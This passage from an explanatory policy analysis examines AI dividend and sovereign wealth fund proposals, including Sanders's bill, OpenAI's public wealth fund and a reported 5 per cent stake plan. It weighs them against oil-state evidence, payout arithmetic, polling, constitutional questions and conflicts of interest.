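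Kulveit and colleagues add that governments need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials as well as to pay taxes. These employees can refuse orders, and even dictators have to worry about revolts. AI could do much of the work these employees do and could help a government detect and stop protests. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so AI could make a government far less dependent on its citizens than oil has.

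Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still receive a basic income and live well, but argue that these people would have less power over the government that paid it. In the schemes covered so far, recipients defended their payments by voting, protesting or going to court. If AI made voting and protest less effective, an AI dividend could become easier to cut just as people came to depend on it.

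*Position* concludes that governments should pass a token tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. It supports its comparison with oil states by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The next legislature could also undo an early law, as Alberta's dividend showed.

Oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource rents per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share more when they face a credible threat of revolt. The comparison shows that rents don't always lead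 to neglect, but their explanation also supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry, because AI could reduce that threat.

The evidence on democracy is mixed too. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined their data in 2014 and found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. They thought this was because governments had by then taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and were keeping more of the rent.

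If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who controls the money. A government that owned much of the AI industry and spent the profits itself would resemble those oil states more than a government that taxed private companies or passed the money on to citizens would.

A country's institutions before the windfall also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. In a model described by Princeton University, regions with more education and stronger social ties before extraction begins are also much more likely to escape the curse. Drago and Laine use Norway as an example, though one reader of their essays objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions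 made the difference.

The United States, Taiwan and South Korea were democracies before the AI boom, so evidence from oil suggests they have a fairly good chance of keeping their institutions if AI provides only part of government revenue. That evidence is much less useful for predicting what would happen if governments no longer needed most people as workers, soldiers or officials, because no oil state has been in that position.

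## AI dividend proposals tested against the record

Several US proposals in 2026 would give the public a share of AI companies' profits or stock. Congress had passed none of them by early December. Senator Bernie Sanders has the most detailed plan, which he says could start by paying everyone in America about $1,000 a year. But his bill would let Congress set the amount each year, and payments of that size would require AI companies to pay their shareholders far larger dividends than they do now.

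### Two earlier plans

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Companies would pay nothing until then, which might make the promise easier to sign. The money was meant for humanity in general, not for one country's citizens.

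Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. Each adult citizen would receive a yearly payment, which Altman thought could reach $13,500 within a decade. He worried that people would keep voting themselves more money, and suggested a constitutional limit on the tax. Mongolia's 2008 election supports that worry, but Alaska's legislators cut their state's payment.

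### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI returned to the idea in an April 2026 policy paper, which proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would hold diversified assets, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The paper says that returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", according to Fortune (2026), but this wording does not commit anyone to a particular payment. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

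Altman suggested a government stake in AI companies to President Donald Trump in early 2025. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that Trump publicly took up the idea in June 2026, saying it would make the public a partner in the AI revolution. It also reports that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5 per cent.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. According to Quartz (2026), other large AI companies would each give 5 per cent too, and a government fund modelled on Alaska's would hold the shares. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree.

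Tom's Hardware values a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI at $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of that each year, it would share $2.1 billion among about 340 million Americans, or roughly $6 each. Adding a 5 per cent stake in Anthropic, at the $1.6 trillion that Reuters estimated after its stock market listing, would raise the payment to about $18. For 5 per cent stakes to pay $1,030 per person, the companies would need a combined value of $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The plan could still give people a symbolic stake in AI, but the payment would be far too small to replace lost wages.

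### Sanders's compulsory fund

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. These companies would pay a tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half of the company.

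Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations, and the government would receive half the shares in those operations only. The shares would go into a Treasury fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would choose from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commissioners would vote on the government's behalf and appoint company directors. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as financial solvency.

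Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, minus running costs. It could use the money for direct payments, but also for health care, education, housing and the environment. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that 5 per cent could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

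Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, the bill will expire and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### Gifts, accounts and borrowed money

Axios also reports that donated AI shares could go into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist, campaigned for the law and wants companies and wealthy people to give to the accounts. Children gain access to the money at 18 and can spend it on permitted uses such as education (Fortune, 2025). In Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*, Gerstner predicts more than $100 billion in additional private commitments within a year. Divided equally among about 73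 million American children, that would be a one-time payment of roughly $1,400 each.

Anthropic has supported similar accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the government would probably need to provide long-term income support. He suggested funding it by taxing AI companies or investment gains. Sanders's bill also quotes an Anthropic proposal for a sovereign wealth fund. California has studied a related idea, universal basic capital, which would give people assets, not just income.

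Joseph Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University, wants state and national funds that borrow money to buy shares in AI companies. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, he also suggests taxing the AI industry's use of electricity, land and the internet, and asking companies for stock options worth 1 per cent of their equity each year. The first payments would go to people whose jobs AI had affected, excluding the top tenth of earners, and recipients would have to do weekly community work. Blasi would leave the funds' payments to legislators, although he complains that Alaska's politicians "raid" the dividend there.

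| Plan | Source of money | Owner | Payout rule | Legal protection | Rival claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Not settled | A public fund | Returns could go to citizens | Not settled | Not settled |
| Reported 5% plan | Shares that AI companies give | A government fund, or children | Not settled | Not settled; would probably need an act of Congress | The federal budget, if the government keeps the shares |
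| Sanders's bill | Half of each AI company's shares | A Treasury fund | Up to 5% of the fund's average value in a year | Ordinary law | Health care, education, housing and the environment |
| Gifts to Trump Accounts | Companies and wealthy donors | Each child | Access at 18 | The money belongs to the child | None after the deposit |
| Amodei's income support | Taxes on AI companies or investment gains | The government, until it pays | Not settled | Not settled | All other public spending |
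| Blasi's funds | Loans, taxes, gifts and stock options | State and national funds | Company dividends and some investment gains | Not settled | Loan repayments, later public projects |

### What $7 trillion would pay

Sanders's figure of more than $1,000 assumes that Congress spends the full 5 per cent on cash and that the fund has no running costs:

- $7 trillion × 5 per cent = $350 billion
- $350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

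Now suppose AI shares lose 60 per cent of their value. The fund falls to $2.8 trillion, and the payment depends on which values the government averages. The second row of the table follows the rule in Sanders's bill, which averages the fund's month-end values over the year, and assumes the crash comes halfway through that year. The last row assumes the fund was worth $7 trillion in each of the previous four years.

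| Payment rule | Payment per person after the crash | Share of the remaining fund |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of current value | $412 | 5% |
| 5% of the average over one year | $721 | 8.75% |
| 5% of the average over five years | $906 | 11% |

If share prices did not recover, the payment under a five-year average would fall to $412 or less by the fifth year. Under the bill's one-year average, it would reach that level the year after the crash.

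With the one-year average, Congress would also have to guess its spending limit. It normally decides spending before a year begins, but the limit for that year would depend on share prices up to the last day. Legislators might therefore promise more than the law let them spend. Alaska avoids this problem by using only years that have already ended.

None of these rules ties the payment to inflation. Share values often rise faster than inflation over long periods, so the payment could keep up anyway, but the bill does not guarantee this.

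Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies "would bear the losses, not the federal government", which is true in the sense that the government would not lose money it had spent on shares. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value. A household that had planned on $1,030 and received $412 would have $618 less than it expected.

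### Where the cash would come from

The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell them at all, and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends the companies pay their shareholders. He acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. When reporters asked what would happen if they remained unprofitable, he said, "We will see what happens," according to Fortune (2026). He added that the public would not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it."

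To provide the fund with $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay dividends worth 5 per cent of their market value. They would pay $700 billion in total, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. At a value of $1.6 trillion, Anthropic would have to pay about $80 billion a year, although it was still unprofitable in November 2026.

Technology companies usually pay dividends of much less than 5 per cent. If AI companies paid 1 per cent, the fund would collect $70 billion a year, or about $206 per person. At half a per cent, it would collect about $103 per person. The commissioners could use their votes to demand larger dividends, but a company that pays out its profits has less money to train the next model or build data centres. Companies without profits would have to borrow or sell assets to pay dividends.

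The bill therefore does better than Mongolia's payments in one respect, because the payment would have to wait for revenue if Congress kept to the ban on forced sales and spent only the fund's dividends. But politicians have already mentioned $1,000. If the dividends brought in $206 per person, Congress would face pressure to provide the missing $824 per person, or $280 billion a year, from taxes or borrowing.

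Congress could instead amend the law to let the fund sell shares. If dividends provided 1 per cent and sales provided the other 4 per cent, the fund would own only about a third of the companies after ten years, down from half. Selling would be especially costly in a crash, when prices are low. If a crash left the fund worth $2.8 trillion, the government would have to sell about a tenth of its shares in one year to pay $906 each.

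Owning only AI shares makes the payment riskier. Suppose AI shares fall by 60 per cent and other shares fall by 20 per cent. A fund invested entirely in AI would lose 60 per cent, while one with a third of its money in AI would lose about 33 per cent. If each fund started with $7 trillion, a payment of 5 per cent of current value would then be about $412 from the AI-only fund and about $690 from the mixed one. Norway's fund spreads its money across thousands of companies. Sanders's fund could not do this unless it sold some of its AI shares. OpenAI's proposal is safer on this point because its fund would hold a wider range of assets.

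Blasi suggests borrowing to buy shares, which would increase the risk. If a fund borrows $100 billion to buy AI shares and they fall by 60 per cent, it still owes $100 billion but its shares are worth only $40 billion. Blasi's plan is more prudent than Mongolia's borrowing, which paid for cash transfers and left no assets, but taxpayers or recipients would still have to cover the loss.

### Whether Congress would have to pay

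Under Sanders's bill, 5 per cent of the fund is "authorized to be appropriated" each year. An authorisation permits spending, but no money leaves the fund until Congress also approves an appropriation. Congress could approve the full amount, a smaller one or nothing.

Alaska has been in a very similar position since 2017. If Congress spent the same share of the money on cash payments as Alaska's legislature did in 2026, about 17 per cent, each person would receive roughly $175. The bill also allows spending on health care and schools, which could take the rest. It cites Alaska as a model and lists the state's payments from 2022 to 2025, but does not address why they fell.

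A separate share for households would help. For example, the law could set aside half of the yearly amount for equal payments and require the Treasury to send them without another vote. A later Congress could still repeal that law, but it would have to do so openly.

No law reserves the returns on the government's existing company shares for citizens. The government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, but citizens received no dividend from the rise. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025 and notes that the income goes back to the government without any specific purpose. Citizens would have no better claim on AI shares that the government held in the same way.

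Trump Accounts protect deposited money much better, because each child owns it. But adults get nothing, and a child born after donors lose interest may receive much less. An account also does not replace a parent's lost wages, since the child normally can't use the money before 18.

Amodei's tax-funded income support could begin before companies pay dividends. A tax on investment gains would also reach people who profit from AI without owning shares in AI companies. However, the money would enter the same budget that pays for pensions and defence, at a time when AI might already be reducing revenue from taxes on wages.

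### What the polls measured

Verasight, a US survey company, questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, as Sanders's bill came out (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 69 per cent supported his central idea, which is to make the largest AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly controlled fund. Support was 64 per cent when the question mentioned Sanders.

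A smaller share chose a dividend when given a list of policies. For *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), published on 13 July, Verasight asked 1,000 adults which of seven AI policies they would request from state or federal policymakers. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 per cent, was to tax AI companies and data centres and use the money for a dividend to all Americans. The margin of error was 3.1 percentage points. About 60 per cent did not choose the dividend, even though they could tick as many policies as they liked.

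JUST Capital, a non-profit that surveys Americans about business, found that 65 per cent thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support was 75 per cent among Democrats, 62 per cent among Republicans and 57 per cent among independents. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, though the youngest adults preferred public ownership and similar plans.

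Support drops sharply when a question describes the government as the owner. Opinion Today, a newsletter that collects polls, reports one in which 19 per cent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies, 49 per cent thought it was not, and 32 per cent were undecided. That question did not mention AI or payments, so the result does not directly contradict Verasight's. But opponents of Sanders's fund would probably call it government ownership, while supporters would call it the public's share.

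The polls are good evidence that many Americans like the idea of sharing AI wealth, but weak evidence that they would defend a payment later. Nobody has received one yet, and none of the questions asked people to choose between a dividend and something else they value. In Mongolia, direct payments were much less popular when people could choose schools, health care or investment instead.

### Can the government take half of a company?

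Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) questions whether the plan would survive a constitutional challenge. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. It also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, among the states by population. Half the stock of the largest AI companies would be worth trillions of dollars, so shareholders would have a strong incentive to sue.

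Sanders's bill classifies the measure as an excise tax on AI activity. Excise taxes do not have to be apportioned among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to tax companies for doing business. This is a serious argument, but a tax that takes half of a company, whether or not it makes a profit, goes much further than ordinary business taxes. We can't confidently predict how the Court would rule.

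Voluntary gifts would avoid the question of compensation, but company directors have legal duties to shareholders, who may object to giving away billions of dollars. The government took its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes chip factories. A deal with AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress, Axios reports. The companies also have different legal structures and investors, so the same transfer might not work for all of them, according to The Next Web.

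### Would companies invest less?

The Hoover Institution warns that taking shares would discourage investment. Supporters of a one-time tax can reply that it applies to companies investors have already built, so if it comes as a surprise, it can't change their decisions to invest in those companies.

Sanders's bill weakens this reply because its tax is ongoing. A new company would have to hand over half its shares once its AI sales passed $200 million a year, so a founder would have a strong reason to keep sales just below that threshold. Whenever a taxed company issued more shares, even to pay employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

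Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $200 billion and must keep a half share. If the company sells $20 billion of new shares, it is worth $220 billion and the fund's stake rises to $110 billion. The new investors expect shares worth the $20 billion they paid, which leaves the earlier private owners with $90 billion, down from $100 billion. They lose $10 billion by raising $20 billion, so they would agree to the sale only if the new project was exceptionally profitable. The company might borrow instead, which would make it more likely to fail in a crash.

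A lower percentage would do less harm. Sanders could also exempt money that companies raise after the first transfer, but the fund's stake would then shrink over time. Or he could tax only profits above a normal return, though those are hard to measure in the AI industry.

The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that investors would value the companies as highly after the transfer as before it. If the new rules caused total value to fall by 30 per cent, the fund would start with $4.9 trillion, and paying out 5 per cent of it would give each person about $720.

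Axios raises the related objection that the transfer would reduce the value of pension funds and retirement accounts. Someone with $100,000 in savings, a tenth of it in the taxed companies, would lose about $5,000, or roughly five years of the promised payments. People without savings would lose nothing and receive the same payment, so the plan would still favour poorer households. Axios also warns that the government would get half of everything from Amazon to Nvidia. This overstates the bill's reach, since Amazon would keep its shops after the separation, but nearly all of Nvidia's business might be covered.

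### When the regulator is also the owner

A government that owns AI shares profits when AI companies do, so Axios points out that it would have a financial interest in deciding whether to restrict a new OpenAI model. The 5 per cent plan became public within days of the government delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and some investors told Axios that the plan looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to gain favour. Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Taxes on company profits already create some conflict of interest, but a large stake would make it much stronger.

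Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that the government would do whatever it took to stop these companies from failing. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and millions of people expecting a yearly payment might want it to.

Sanders answers the concern about regulation by giving the shares to a separate commission. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, or work for any of them for five years after leaving the commission. The directors they appointed could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. Sanders regards this control as a main purpose of the bill, because it would let the public stop AI developments that cause harm.

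But the bill combines two aims that can conflict. If the commission blocked a product to save jobs, the companies would earn less and so would the fund. Just as Hammond expected Alaskans to defend the Permanent Fund, Americans with an AI dividend might defend AI profits, including against safety rules. Few people would care about $6 a year, but many probably would care about $1,000 or more, especially if they had lost their jobs. A diversified fund would reduce this problem because less of the payment would depend on AI companies.

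The American Action Forum, a US think tank, objects that Sanders's plan would harm competition. The same commission would own half of every large AI company, so it would gain little when one took customers from another. The bill bans the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors. That should prevent direct instructions to raise prices, but company directors would still know that their largest shareholder also owned half of each large rival.

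### People outside the United States

Sanders says in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the wealth from AI must benefit humanity because humanity's collective knowledge made AI possible. His bill would pay only Americans and fund services for people in the United States. OpenAI's proposal mentions "every citizen", which could leave out immigrants who live and pay taxes in the country. A writer in Kenya or Brazil whose work helped train a model would get nothing from either plan.

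The practical argument for paying the dividend only to Americans is that Congress answers to American voters and can tax only companies within its reach, while other governments could tax the AI services their residents buy. This reasonably explains who can collect the money, but it does not justify limiting the benefits to Americans if the claim to them comes from everyone's work. Dividing $350 billion equally among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each about $43 a year. That would mean far more to the world's poorest people than to most Americans, but American voters would have little reason to protect it.
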